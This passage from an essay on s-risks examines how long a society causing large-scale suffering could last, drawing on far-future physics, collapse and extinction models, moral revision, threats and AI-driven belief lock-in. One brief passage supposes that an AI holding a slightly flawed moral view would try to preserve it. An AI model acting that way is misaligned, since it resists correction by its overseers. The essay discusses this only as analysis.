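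Repairing stored records would use very little of this energy. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10^-21 joules. Suppose a society keeps five copies of a record of 10^15 bits, and one bit in a thousand goes wrong each year. At this minimum, a million years of repairs would take about 0.014 joules. Hardware a billion times less efficient would need about four kilowatt-hours. Running minds takes far more energy, which is why physicists who ask how long life can last have concentrated on thinking rather than memory.

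### Could life slow down forever?

In 1979 the physicist Freeman Dyson asked whether life could continue forever on a finite supply of energy. He assumed that consciousness depends on how a system is organised, not on what it is made of. A creature could then adapt to a cooling universe by living at a lower temperature. If its temperature halved, all its processes would run at half speed and use a quarter of the power, so each thought would take twice as long but use half as much energy.

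For humans, Krauss and Starkman use a temperature of about 300 kelvin (degrees above absolute zero), a heat output of about 200 watts and one "moment of consciousness" per second, so each moment takes about 200 joules. An equally complex being at 3 kelvin would have one moment every 100 seconds and use 0.02 watts, so each moment would take about 2 joules.

As a creature cools, the most heat it can radiate falls with the cube of its temperature, while the waste heat it produces falls only with the square, so below a certain temperature it can't get rid of its heat fast enough. Dyson's solution was for the creature to hibernate. It would think for a while and then sleep while its radiators continued to cool it, and the periods of sleep would become longer as the universe got colder.

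Suppose the creature's temperature falls in proportion to t^-p, where t is time, and the fraction of time it spends awake falls in proportion to its temperature. Then its subjective time, the time it experiences, accumulates at a rate proportional to t^-2p, and it uses energy at a rate proportional to t^-3p. If p is 0.4, these rates fall as t^-0.8 and t^-1.2, so its total subjective time is infinite but its total energy use is finite. The same is true for any p above 1/3 and up to 1/2. *The Ultimate Fate of Life in an Accelerating Universe* calls this combination "Dyson's condition".

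If Dyson were right, a bad state that adopted this way of life could in principle contain an infinite amount of suffering. Krauss and Starkman give several reasons to doubt that he was. In a universe whose expansion keeps accelerating at a constant rate, space has a minimum temperature, about 2 × 10^-30 kelvin by their figures. A creature could not run colder than this without using energy for refrigeration, so every thought would require some minimum amount of energy, and a finite supply of energy would allow only a finite number of thoughts.

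They argue that the plan would fail even without this minimum temperature. A hibernating creature needs an alarm clock, and every clock built from a finite amount of matter eventually breaks. If nobody is awake to repair it, the creature never wakes up. Memory is also finite, so the creature has to erase old information to make room for new thoughts, and each erasure uses energy. They accept that a computer might avoid this energy use by shuffling the same data back and forth forever, but they would not call that life. Some suffering might still take this repetitive form. If a simulation of one painful hour could produce any feeling at all, it might produce the same pain on every repetition.

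According to *Scientific Eschatology*, Dyson suggested that the angles between a finite number of stars or other structures could serve as a memory that grows as the universe expands. *Dark Energy and Life's Ultimate Future* reports a proposal by John Barrow and Sigbjørn Hervik to draw energy from temperature differences that arise when the universe expands slightly unevenly. *Eternal inflation, black holes, and the future of civilizations* agrees with Krauss and Starkman and concludes that an eternal civilisation seems impossible even in principle.

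The physics of the far future is more certain than any prediction about the beings who might live in it. *A Resource Letter on Physical Eschatology* notes that there is still no settled definition of life, let alone a predictive theory of it. But nothing in the dispute between Dyson and his critics suggests that a state of large-scale suffering couldn't last a million years, or even a trillion. Krauss and Starkman think beings with a metabolism like ours could have enough energy for more than 10^50 years, although other problems, such as the decay of matter, might end life sooner.

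Dyson's slowed life is unrelated to the slow mode, which fades slowly because society rarely leaves the state behind it, however fast its members think. Over a million calendar years, a being at 3 kelvin that never hibernated would experience only 10,000 years, while a digital mind that ran a thousand times faster than a human brain would experience a billion. If suffering depends on how much time the victims experience, a society of these digital minds could contain 100,000 times as much of it per victim as a society of the slowed beings, even if both states lasted equally long and had the same exit rate.

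### Waiting for a colder universe

Because Landauer's limit is proportional to temperature, a civilisation might be able to do more computation with its energy if it waited until the universe had cooled. Sandberg and his colleagues proposed this in *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (2017) as a possible reason why humans see no signs of aliens. Advanced civilisations might be "aestivating", as some animals do when they sleep through a hot summer. Space is now about 2.7 kelvin. If it cooled to the minimum on Krauss and Starkman's figures, each erasure would take about 10^30 times less energy, so the same fuel could support about 10^30 times as many erasures.

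This would make s-risks more worrying, since nearly all of a civilisation's computation, including any that involved suffering, would still lie ahead. *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* (2019) argues that the calculation is wrong. Waiting would help if a computer could only dump its entropy into the general background, but the present universe is full of matter and radiation that are far from maximum disorder. A civilisation can use these to absorb the entropy from its erasures at any time, so it gains nothing by waiting for the background to cool.

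Even if waiting did bring gains, the civilisation would have to survive the wait. At the expansion rate Krauss and Starkman assume, space would take about 1.2 trillion years to cool that far. With an exit rate of one in a million per year, a civilisation would have practically no chance of keeping its plan for that long. At one in a trillion per year, it would have about a 30% chance. So only a society already far more stable than one that lasts a million years could make very large gains by waiting.

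### The rarity of ordered states

A subtler argument is that only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of a society's parts form a working society, and a smaller fraction still form a particular social order with its police, laws and supply of victims. If change is largely random, it should eventually lead to one of the far more numerous arrangements without that order.

This argument would hold if societies changed at random from one arrangement to another. But the same reasoning would suggest that animals fall apart almost immediately, since very few arrangements of their atoms are alive. Animals stay alive because they constantly repair themselves, and their lineages survive because they reproduce. How long an ordered state lasts depends on how often something disrupts it and how often the repairs fail.

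In a simple Markov chain, a state's rarity determines only the ratio of its entry rate to its exit rate, not the exit rate itself. Suppose a system spends one millionth of its time in an ordered state over the very long run. It might enter that state about once every million years and stay for one year, or about once every trillion years and stay for a million. An entrenched order could therefore be extremely unlikely to arise by chance and still be very hard to leave once someone had deliberately built it.

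An order that needs continual repair may disappear quickly if the repairs stop, so a society that depends on a single maintenance system could be stable for thousands of years and then collapse within a few years. Some sources of suffering, such as wild animal life on seeded planets, are less vulnerable because they don't need a civilisation to maintain them. Brian Tomasik has speculated that simple physical processes might involve some suffering, in which case disorder would not end suffering completely.

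Entropy would probably end such a state in the extremely distant future. Sandberg describes a result he first read about on mathematician John Baez's blog. If the universe expands forever but never cools to absolute zero, particles gain so much entropy by moving apart that even atoms eventually tend to break apart on their own. Sandberg told 80,000 Hours that this is a good reason to think the future is finite, but that it would take too long to worry about.

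### Extinction

Extinction would end a bad state for good. The philosopher Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, examines what high estimates of existential risk imply about the value of the future. He uses a model by Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski in which every century has the same value v and the same risk r of human extinction. The expected value of the future is then

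v × (1 - r)/r

At a risk of 20% per century, this comes to 4v, or four further centuries on average. At 0.1% per century, it is 999 centuries. Thorstad chose 20% to represent the pessimists, and it is close to some published estimates. Ord puts the risk of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six, and participants at a 2008 Oxford conference gave a median estimate of 19% for human extinction by 2100.

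Thorstad uses the model to challenge the view that reducing existential risk has astronomical value, but it applies equally to lasting suffering. If v is the suffering in one century of a bad state, a constant extinction risk of 20% per century means the state will produce, on average, only about 4v more suffering. The chance that it lasts a million years is about one in 10^969. It is therefore inconsistent to believe both that extinction risk will always be this high and that a million years of large-scale suffering is a realistic possibility. For the state to last a million years on average, the risk would have to be about 0.01% per century, which is 2,000 times lower.

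Growth in the amount of suffering would increase the total without changing the lifespan. If suffering rose in proportion to the number of centuries that had passed, the expected total at a 20% risk would be 20 times the present century's amount. If it rose with the square of that number, as it might while a civilisation spread, the expected total would be 180 times the present century's amount. Both totals are still tiny by the standards of s-risks.

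The weak point is the assumption that the risk stays constant. Many people who consider the present very dangerous also accept what Thorstad calls the time of perils hypothesis, that the risk will fall to a low level if humanity survives the next few centuries. Suppose the risk is 20% per century for three centuries and 0.01% per century afterwards. Humanity then has about a 51% chance of surviving the dangerous period, and its expected future is about 512,000 years instead of 400. If the dangerous period lasts twenty centuries, the expected future is only about 12,000 years. Thorstad thinks the hypothesis is probably false. If so, a long and happy future is less likely, but lasting s-risks are also much less likely.

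The conditions that would entrench a bad state might also end the time of perils. A world government that controlled every dangerous weapon would remove the risk of nuclear war between rival powers, and universal surveillance could stop a small group from releasing a deadly virus. But a single government could also destroy everyone through one bad decision. Some estimates of present existential risk include the risk of a permanent dystopia. That part is the chance of entering a bad state, so it should not count towards the rate at which humanity would leave one.

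### Collapse and recovery

A society might also collapse without its members going extinct. Sandberg fitted curves to the lifespans of past civilisations and concluded that they have something like a half-life. He told 80,000 Hours that the risk of collapse does not seem to increase with age, which suggests that civilisations fall through bad luck rather than a gradual build-up of decadence. He found much the same for kingdoms and other states. He adds that people may not count a society that collapsed almost immediately as a civilisation, which would hide any early period of high risk.

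*The Pattern of Agrarian Civilization Survivorship and Its Consequences* reaches a similar result for agrarian civilisations, and Arbesman (2011) found that the lifetimes of empires also follow an exponential curve, as they would if the risk were constant. A constant risk does not fit the early rise in risk that Scheffer and colleagues found for states, a pattern that, according to Washington State University, appeared in societies from Europe to the Americas. This disagreement has little bearing on a million-year state, since none of these studies found a risk that keeps rising with age. The difficulty for such a state is that the risk is high. If an average lifespan of 200 years came from a constant risk, half of all states would end within about 139 years.

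Sandberg suggests protecting against bad luck with backup civilisations, so that when one collapses the others can resettle its territory. Suppose each settlement collapses once every 200 years on average and, as long as at least one survives, people rebuild each fallen settlement in the same form within 20 years on average. Two settlements would last about 1,300 years before both were in ruins at the same time. Five would last about 660,000 years, and six about six million. A social order could therefore last for millions of years even if each of its settlements was as short-lived as a historical state.

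As with stored records, the calculation assumes that the settlements collapse independently. A shared disaster once every 100,000 years, such as a plague or a flaw in the AI that governs them all, would limit the average survival time to about 100,000 years. Better defences against such disasters would then extend it far more than additional settlements would. For the state to persist, the people who rebuilt would also have to restore the old order, and survivors of a cruel regime might start a different one.

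*Projections of Earth's Technosphere* simulates collapse and recovery in ten futures, with 200 runs of each and each run covering a thousand years. Every year, the civilisation uses up some of its resources and may suffer a random disaster. It collapses if a disaster strikes or its resources run out, then partially recovers after decades of inactivity. Seven of the ten futures collapsed in every run. The share of time civilisation was active ranged from 38% to 100%.

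The future that most resembles an entrenched tyranny, "Big Brother is Watching", first collapsed after about 200 years on average and collapsed nearly ten times in a thousand years. It collapsed so often because its parameters let each recovery restore only 15% of its original resources. The original resources would last about 333 years if no disaster struck first, so 15% lasts about 50 years. The society then collapses again and lies dormant for 40 years.

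This is poor evidence that tyrannies cannot last, because the researchers chose the parameters to fit each story rather than estimating them from history. The two futures that never collapsed had no resource depletion and no random disasters, so collapse was impossible under the model's rules. Recovery is also partly an assumption, since the rules restore some resources after every collapse.

In most of the simulated futures that collapsed, the share of resources restored after a collapse and the speed at which society used them up mattered most. The rate of random disasters mattered most in only one. If this is roughly right, how long a bad order lasted would depend less on avoiding every disaster than on how much of it survived each one. The simulations track technology and resources but not who holds power, so they cannot show whether a cruel government would return as technology recovered.

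### The effect on good and bad states

Collapse and extinction would also end good states, and they would shorten the most durable states the most. In an earlier example, 1% of open periods led to a bad state, but society spent about 63% of its time in bad states because their exit rate was 10^-6 per year, compared with 10^-3 for good states. If both kinds of state also face a collapse risk of 10^-4 per year, and a new open period follows each collapse, the average good state shortens from 1,000 years to about 900, and the average bad state from a million years to about 9,900. Society then spends less than 2% of its time in bad states.

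This is encouraging only if bad states tend to last longer than good ones. If the original exit rates were swapped, society would spend 99.5% of its time in good states without the risk of collapse, but only about 66% with it. Most of the difference would go to open periods, each of which could turn out well or badly. Extinction would remove even the chance of a good outcome, so relying on it to limit how long suffering can last means accepting the same limit on everything good.

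## Would a long-lived civilisation correct itself?

Collapse or extinction would end a bad state by destroying the society that maintains it. The society could also notice that it is doing something terrible and stop. Whether a civilisation would do this is hard to judge, partly because "self-correction" can mean two things, one that would help end a bad state and one that would help it persist.

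Error correction restores a stored goal, rule or record to its original form after damage, whereas moral revision changes the goal or rule because people judge it wrong. Suppose a constitution allows companies to run digital workers that suffer, and a sympathetic clerk secretly adds a ban to one copy. The backups that protect the constitution from random damage would also undo the clerk's change, because the altered copy would differ from the rest. Better error correction therefore makes a bad state last longer, and only moral revision directly shortens it.

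Learning more facts doesn't guarantee that people will revise their moral values. A farmer who discovers how to keep more chickens alive in a smaller space has corrected a mistake without making the chickens better off. Facts can prompt people to change their values, as when someone learns that fish probably feel pain and stops eating them, but only if they already think pain matters.

*Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) draws a similar distinction for AI. Developers could give an AI a particular moral view or a method for working out what is right. MacAskill thinks an AI with a slightly flawed method might correct the method and eventually reach the right view, while an AI with a slightly flawed view would be more likely to try to preserve it. But he doubts that companies will build AIs that work out their own moral views, because they will want models whose moral judgements are predictable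 and uncontroversial. An AI that revises its own values may also be harder for humans to control.

### The optimistic case

The philosopher Karl Popper held that people never reach certainty but can make progress by guessing at solutions and criticising the guesses. He applied this to politics too. Since every government makes mistakes, he thought people's ability to remove bad rulers without violence mattered more than who ruled.

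In *The Evolution of Culture* (2023), the physicist David Deutsch builds a theory of history on Popper's ideas. (He wrote the essay in 1994, and a modified version appears in his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*.) Deutsch starts from memes, Richard Dawkins's term for ideas that affect people's behaviour and can pass from one person to another. Unlike a gene, a meme has to enter a new mind and then compete there with the person's other ideas, including some she made up herself. A person can also reject an idea just by thinking about it, whereas natural selection can eliminate a gene only through its effects on an animal that carries it.

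Deutsch argues that where people criticise freely and circumstances keep changing, the ideas that last tend to be true and useful. A false idea may suit some people for a while, but it is unlikely to satisfy many people with different purposes for long. In what he calls a static society, ideas last by disabling people's ability to criticise them. Adults prevent most dissent by teaching children to feel guilt or fear at the thought of departing from custom. Every such society also has some version of a secret police or an Inquisition, but these only catch the few people who dissent anyway.

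An optimist can argue that any civilisation that lasted for millions of years would eventually discover and end any large-scale suffering it was causing. On this view, a society that suppresses criticism can't solve new problems, and sooner or later one of them destroys it, so only a society open to criticism could last that long. Its moral knowledge would grow, because criticism exposes moral mistakes as well as factual ones.

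Deutsch's account also gives a reason to expect suffering in static societies, which can remain static only by frustrating people's wishes for relief from hunger, grief and pain. If someone in a traditional village thought of an easier way to grow food or a kinder way to treat children, and it worked, her neighbours would copy it. The change would create new problems and opportunities, which would lead to more ideas, and within a few generations the village would be unrecognisable. If the village has instead stayed the same, Deutsch infers that almost nobody had such ideas, even though everyone wished for relief.

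This is one of the few arguments that link durability itself to suffering. It applies best to societies that depend on human minds, since a regime run by machines would not need to stop its subjects from thinking. It could let them improve other parts of their lives, such as farming and marriage, as long as they left the constitution alone. "AGI and Lock-in" describes something similar, a society that keeps updating its science while its purpose stays fixed.

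Deutsch would probably doubt that a society can separate the two neatly. His example is the knowledge that a certain fruit is poisonous. People pass this knowledge on to save lives, but then one person realises the fruit could kill an enemy, another finds that small doses are pleasant, and a third uses it as medicine. Each use changes the society in ways nobody planned. A regime that allowed real science would have to anticipate such surprises for a million years. Perhaps superintelligent administrators could do that, but there is no evidence either way.

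### What survival selects for

The weakest part of the optimistic argument is the claim that societies must correct their errors to survive. Deutsch himself says that most long-lived societies in history were almost completely static. The only long-lived dynamic society he recognises is the modern West, which has existed for a few centuries. It may outlast the others, but the record so far doesn't show that a society must correct its errors to last.

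Deutsch also thinks selection between societies has little influence on which ideas survive. An idea can outlive the society that held it, and its survival depends mostly on how well it spreads compared with rival ideas in the same society. He illustrates this with a hypothetical bird species that would be most numerous if every bird nested in April. Birds that nest in March take the best sites, so their genes spread, and the species ends up with fewer birds. Ideas can likewise spread at the expense of the people who hold them.

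Even strong selection between societies removes only the errors that endanger a society. Suppose there are a million civilisations, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of collapse per year. Half do reckless weapons research, which doubles the risk. Independently of this, half keep digital workers in misery, which has no effect on the risk. After 5,000 years, fewer than 1% of the survivors would be reckless, but half would still have miserable workers. If the workers' labour made a civilisation richer and cut its risk of collapse by a tenth, the share of survivors with miserable workers would rise to about 62%.

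Free criticism has a similar gap. On Deutsch's account, an idea survives criticism by being useful to the people who choose whether to act on it. Chickens don't make that choice, so the belief that their pain doesn't matter could be false and still suit nearly everyone able to criticise it. Deutsch says people can adopt an idea because it is morally right, so they could eventually reject this belief, but its critics have to argue on the chickens' behalf rather than their own.

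Some kinds of selection might favour altruism. *Convergence and Compromise* (Forethought, 2025), an essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, considers whether altruists might gradually own more of the world because they are more willing to save for later generations. But misers and fanatics who are equally patient would save just as much. Altruists may also have too little time to build up this wealth if lasting decisions about the future are made soon.

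### Slavery and farmed animals

The abolition of slavery is probably the best historical example of moral revision. Slavery was profitable and widespread, and people had kept slaves for at least 4,000 years before Britain banned its slave trade in 1807. By 1888, when Brazil freed its slaves, slavery was illegal throughout the Americas, and today it is legal almost nowhere. If a practice this entrenched tends to end after several thousand years, it has practically no chance of lasting a million.

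How reassuring this is depends on why slavery ended. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that many countries abolished it under pressure from Britain. If so, dozens of abolitions are closer to a single piece of evidence, because most might not have happened if the British campaign had failed. MacAskill's earlier book *What We Owe the Future* argues that abolition was far from inevitable. Historians still disagree about how much economic change contributed to it. Abolition was also reversible, at least at first. France abolished slavery in its colonies in 1794, and Napoleon restored it in 1802.

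Over very long periods, though, it matters less whether abolition was a lucky accident. Suppose the right combination of campaigners, economics and naval power occurs only once every 50,000 years on average. It would still occur about twenty times in a million years. Luck matters most if a society can entrench its values before then. A world government that had permanently fixed the prevailing values of 1700 would presumably have kept slavery.

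To correct itself, a society has to revise its values before someone entrenches them. If a society would abandon some cruel practice once in 2,000 years on average, but someone would entrench its current values once in 500 years on average, it has only a one in five chance of abandoning the practice first. Advanced AI could speed up both processes, by helping people see their moral mistakes sooner and by giving them the means to make those mistakes permanent.

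Farmed animals are a harder test than slaves because they cannot campaign for themselves. Forethought notes that much past progress came from groups who protested, went on strike and argued for themselves. Olaudah Equiano, for instance, who had been a slave, published a widely read autobiography in 1789. Factory farms did not exist in 1900, and over the next century many societies came to treat far more animals far worse, even as they became much more concerned about the rights of women and minorities.

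Still, most of the people who signed petitions against the slave trade in Britain were free and had little to gain from ending it. Sympathy for strangers can therefore change laws, and animals have many human advocates too. They have won bans on some farming methods but have not yet persuaded any country to give up animal farming, which is about 10,000 years old. Digital minds could be in a worse position than enslaved people or animals. MacAskill expects the companies that build them to train them not to ask for rights, so that the companies can keep owning them.

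### Would moral views converge?

If people's moral views tended towards the truth, a long-lived civilisation would have plenty of time to reach it. Moorhouse and MacAskill think it unlikely that, under reasonably good conditions, most people with power would come to understand what makes the future good and act on it. But a surprising number of people who read their drafts thought that even a global dictator would probably do so.

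They accept that people today agree on a good deal, such as the value of health and wealth. But health and wealth are useful for almost any purpose, and the agreement may break down once technology lets people pursue their ultimate goals directly. Someone who values only pleasure might want to turn the future into undifferentiated bliss, which would look like a waste to someone who values fulfilling people's desires. People have also done very little moral reflection so far, so slight differences in how they reflect have had little chance to separate their views. With much more reflection, those differences could lead them to very different conclusions.

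Some agreement results from pressure rather than insight. In 1890, after a long campaign by the US government against polygamy, the president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation that Mormons should give it up. Most Mormons now disapprove of it. The apparent moral progress of recent centuries may also be partly an illusion, because people judge the past by their own values, and history will seem to move towards those values whatever they are. If Germany had won the Second World War, its historians might have described history as progress towards Nazi values.

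Moorhouse and MacAskill's main argument is a dilemma about whether objective moral truths exist. If they do, they may seem alien to most people, and people who learned them might not want to act on them. If they don't, people with different starting points have little reason to end up with the same view, even if none of them makes a factual or logical mistake.

AI advisers might help by finding arguments humans have missed. But people could choose advisers who share their assumptions, as politicians do now, or ignore advice they disliked. Greater wealth might make people more generous, since most people want only so much for themselves. The evidence for this is weak so far. Forethought estimates that the world's billionaires own about $16 trillion and give away about $50 billion a year, which is about 6% of what their wealth would earn at a 5% return.

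These arguments are less discouraging about s-risks than they first appear. Moorhouse and MacAskill ask whether humanity will achieve most of the value it could, which they believe requires hitting a very narrow target. Ending large-scale suffering is a much broader target. People who want bliss and people who want fulfilled desires disagree about the best use of a galaxy, but neither group wants to fill it with agony. People could therefore agree to end large-scale suffering long before they agreed on what the best future would be.

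But they would also have to agree about which beings suffer, and care enough to make sacrifices for them. Two people can both believe that pain is terrible and still disagree about whether a particular program feels any. Such disagreement could be the main obstacle to helping the beings most likely to suffer in large numbers.

### Trade and threats

People who never agree can still make deals, and Moorhouse and MacAskill think such deals are the most likely route to a very good future. They imagine that most people want a pleasant, fairly conventional utopia, while a minority wants to create as much wellbeing as possible. If the majority took the Milky Way and the minority took the other reachable galaxies, both could have nearly everything they wanted. Similarly, if most people were indifferent to digital minds, a minority that cared could pay the majority to treat those minds better.

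Suppose a society produces 100 units of wealth a year, and the minority who object to suffering own one of them. If running digital workers without pain costs an extra 0.1 units a year, the minority could cover the whole cost and keep nine tenths of their wealth. If it costs 5 units, they could pay for only a fifth of the workers even if they spent everything. Trade therefore helps most when suffering is cheap to prevent and the people who object to it have some wealth and power. If a few rulers control everything, perhaps nobody with the power to bargain will object.

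Britain's abolition of slavery in most of its empire in the 1830s is a loose precedent. The government paid slave owners £20 million in compensation and gave nothing to the people they had enslaved.

Paying people not to cause suffering gives them a reason to threaten to cause it. In Moorhouse and MacAskill's example, Alice threatens to mistreat many animals unless Bob, who cares about them, hands over some of his resources. Even if he gives in and the animals are spared, he has less to spend on what he values. Since people with good values may be less willing to make threats themselves, they could lose most of their resources this way even if nobody ever carried out a threat.

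On views that weigh suffering heavily, a small number of threats carried out could outweigh the benefits of a lot of successful trade. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that they have not studied threats in depth, and that little public research exists because writing about threats may encourage them. They hope that superintelligent AI could make trade easier by enforcing contracts that nobody can break, but the same technology could make threats more credible by letting people bind themselves in advance to carry them out. A legal system might forbid threats, but it isn't clear that every group would accept it or that it would last.

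### Feedback between people and AI

Criticism works only if people continue to disagree. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) examines whether chatbots could reduce disagreement without anyone intending it. A language model learns opinions from people, repeats them to its users, and then learns from those users again. The paper suggests that this loop could make a population confident in false beliefs that are hard to dislodge.

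In their mathematical model, a group of people and one AI try to estimate an unknown number. Each person takes a noisy measurement at every step and combines her own evidence with the AI's estimate, which the AI forms partly from everyone's earlier opinions. She treats the AI as an independent source. In fact, she is hearing an echo of her own view, which she counts a second time and passes back to the AI. The outcome depends on

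(N - 1) × λ1 × λ2

where N - 1 is the number of people, λ1 is how much weight the AI gives to each person's stated belief, and λ2 is how much weight each person gives to the AI's. A weight of 1 means taking the other's belief as seriously as one's own. If the product is 1 or less, everyone eventually reaches the true answer. If it is more than 1, the group is certain to settle on a wrong one.

The product is the factor by which a belief gains weight each time it goes round the loop. If it is 1.1, a hundred trips multiply the belief's weight by about 13,800. New measurements add evidence only at a steady rate, so they can't outweigh the repeated early ones. If the product is 0.9, the effect of repetition fades and the new measurements outweigh it. With 100 people, even a low level of trust, with both weights just above 0.1, makes the product exceed 1.

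The theorem is less alarming than it sounds. It counts any error as false, however small, so a group that settled on 10.01 when the right answer was 10 would have locked in a false belief. The people in the model never talk to each other and never realise that they are hearing their own opinions. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that real people probably also give less weight to each opinion as the group grows. They expect that giving every user a personal model would only replace one large echo chamber with many small ones. Yet by their formula, one person alone with an AI reaches the threshold only if at least one of them trusts the other more than itself.

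In further simulations, a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, played 100 people with opinions on four contested topics from Reddit, such as whether population decline is good for young people. Another copy of the model played an expert who secretly took its views from the group. On all four topics, the group moved from a mixture of opinions towards one end of the scale. This shows that the loop can produce agreement among language models that researchers have told to trust an authority. The result is much weaker evidence about humans, who have other sources of information and sometimes disagree with experts.

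Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real people in WildChat, a collection of about 838,000 conversations that 167,000 people had with versions of ChatGPT over a year. They measured the variety of ideas in users' messages, focusing on morality, politics and religion. This variety declined over time among people who used GPT-4 but increased among those who used the cheaper GPT-3.5-turbo. In their main measure, the trend turned downwards at each of three dates when the website switched to a newer version of a model, as they would expect if the newer version had absorbed its users' opinions.

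When Qiu and colleagues followed the most active 1% of users individually, variety fell after updates on all six measures, but only two of the declines were statistically significant. They call the evidence preliminary and say they don't know why the declines occurred. A new version might, for instance, attract different kinds of questions. They recommend randomised experiments, which AI companies are in the best position to run.

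A year of conversations can't show that beliefs will stay narrow for a decade, let alone a million years. Facts that AI systems discover for themselves could also break the loop, as could people who check what they hear. The study is relevant mainly because it describes how a society might stop producing critics without persecuting dissenters or frightening children. If that happened while people were making lasting decisions about digital minds, a mistaken consensus could do much more harm than it otherwise would.

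### Keeping revision possible

Giving laws an expiry date is one way to keep mistakes from becoming permanent. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* proposes that major new laws and institutions should lapse unless people renew them, perhaps every 20 years. Thomas Jefferson similarly argued to James Madison that every constitution and law naturally expires after 19 years because the earth belongs to the living.

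A successful modern example is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its members began with interim agreements, started to negotiate permanent ones after five years, and brought those into force four years later. Starting with temporary agreements helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. Forethought suggests the same approach for AI rights and the ownership of space, where nobody yet knows enough to make a permanent decision.

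In societies of digital minds, laws might have to expire after a set amount of computing rather than a set number of years. If the minds ran a thousand times faster than human brains, a 20-year law would last for 20,000 years of their experience. Interest groups might also spend huge sums to influence each renewal, as MacAskill concedes in a footnote. And an expiry date achieves nothing if voters can't vote against renewal. A regime that designed its own citizens could make sure they always voted to renew its laws.

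A more ambitious proposal is a long reflection, a period in which humanity puts off irreversible decisions until it has thought carefully about what it wants. MacAskill treats this as one version of what he calls "viatopia", a state from which society can steer itself towards a very good future without knowing in advance what that future is. In this state, existential risk would be low, many moral views could flourish, and people would make major decisions thoughtfully. In an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in February 2026, he warned that locking in today's best guesses could also lock in errors that people can't yet see.

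A long reflection would need protection from anyone who would rather seize power than reflect, and an authority strong enough to provide that protection might itself become dangerous. The reflection would also leave existing harms in place unless people dealt with them separately.

The deeper difficulty is that people can also revise good arrangements. If a ban on painful digital labour came up for renewal every 20 years and had a 1% chance of failing each time, it would last 2,000 years on average. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, it would need a failure rate of about 1 in 72,000 per vote. In *How can we influence the long-term future?*, Baumann expects values to change in many ways before they settle, if they ever do, and finds it hard to say in which direction. Such change is drift rather than moral revision, and it could make a society more cruel as easily as less cruel.

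Whether openness reduces suffering therefore depends on whether societies adopt good rules more easily than they lose them. Suppose the ban has a 0.1% chance of lapsing at each vote and, once lapsed, a 5% chance of being restored at each later vote. Society would then spend about 2% of its time without the ban, or roughly 20,000 years in every million. If lapsing and restoring were equally likely, it would spend half its time without the ban. A society that could entrench its rules today, with a 90% chance of choosing the right one, would have a 10% chance of lacking the ban permanently. On average, that is worse than an open society that lacks the ban 2% of the time, but much better than one that lacks it half the time.

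A compromise is to make a few protections very hard to remove and leave everything else open to change. Germany's constitution, for example, forbids any amendment that would weaken its guarantee of human dignity. A permanent ban on torture would probably do more good than harm by almost anyone's standards. But whoever wrote it would have to decide which beings it covered, and a guarantee of human dignity does not protect chickens or digital workers.

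## How likely is lasting large-scale suffering, and how much weight should it get?

Several writers have published judgements about how likely s-risks are, but they answer different questions and generally leave out how long the suffering would last.

### Published estimates

Tomasik gives the most specific figure, in an essay last updated in July 2019. He thinks there is about a 70% chance that, if humans or their descendants colonise space, this will cause more suffering than it prevents. He gives about 30% to the reverse outcome, in which technological development prevents more suffering than it causes. Someone who thought colonisation only 50% likely would therefore put the overall chance of it causing more suffering than it prevents at 35%. The estimate counts only suffering, so the 70% could include a future with a billion happy people for every miserable one. It also ignores any compromise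 between people who want to settle space and people who want to reduce suffering.

The 70% includes futures in which colonisation increases suffering only slightly, so it is not the probability of an s-risk. It also doesn't depend on how long the suffering lasts. A cruel empire that added to total suffering would count whether it collapsed after a century or lasted a billion years.

DiGiovanni says that the worst s-risks seem much less likely than human extinction, without giving a number. The staff of 80,000 Hours make a similar guess about outcomes worse than extinction, though they say they don't know how likely s-risks are. Max Daniel argued in his 2017 talk that s-risks are not much less likely than extinction caused by AI. The two may not disagree, since Daniel was talking about s-risks in general and DiGiovanni only about the worst of them.

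Estimating the probability of s-risks by comparing them with extinction is only as precise as the estimate for extinction. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal reports that AI experts in one survey gave estimates of the chance of human extinction within five years ranging from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10. If the worst s-risks were a hundred times less likely than extinction, their probability would be between 1 in 10 trillion and 1 in 1,000.

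The main reason to think extremely bad futures are less likely than extremely good ones is that people try to bring about good ones. A very bad future would require things to go wrong in quite specific ways. Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* that future agents might want what we would want after careful reflection, or things we consider neutral. They are very unlikely to want exactly what we consider bad, because there are so many other things to want.

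This is a good argument against expecting anyone to deliberately fill the future with pain. It is weaker against suffering as a by-product, which requires only indifference, and Brauner and Grosse-Holz accept that such side effects could be devastating. The argument also barely applies to moderately good and moderately bad futures, since people might bring about either without intending to.

### Combining the factors

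A rough way to include duration is to multiply the chance that society becomes entrenched, the chance that an entrenched society contains large-scale suffering, and the number of years it lasts. No source supports the inputs below. They are only meant to show which inputs matter most.

| Case | Chance of entrenchment | Chance of large-scale suffering, given entrenchment | Duration in years | Expected years of large-scale suffering |
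|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting assumptions | 20% | 5% | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Moral revision makes suffering less likely | 20% | 0.5% | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| Decay or collapse shortens the state | 20% | 5% | 10,000 | 100 |
| Both | 20% | 0.5% | 10,000 | 10 |
| The state lasts much longer | 20% | 5% | 1,000,000,000 | 10,000,000 |

The starting assumptions reproduce the 1% chance of a bad state and the 10,000 expected years of the earlier Markov chain.

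Duration can raise the expected time far more than the two probabilities can. If entrenchment were certain, the expected time would increase only fivefold, to 50,000 years. If every entrenched society contained large-scale suffering, the expected time would increase twentyfold. But nobody can rule out that some states would last a thousand times longer or shorter than a million years. Any of the three numbers, if low enough, can reduce the expected time to almost nothing.

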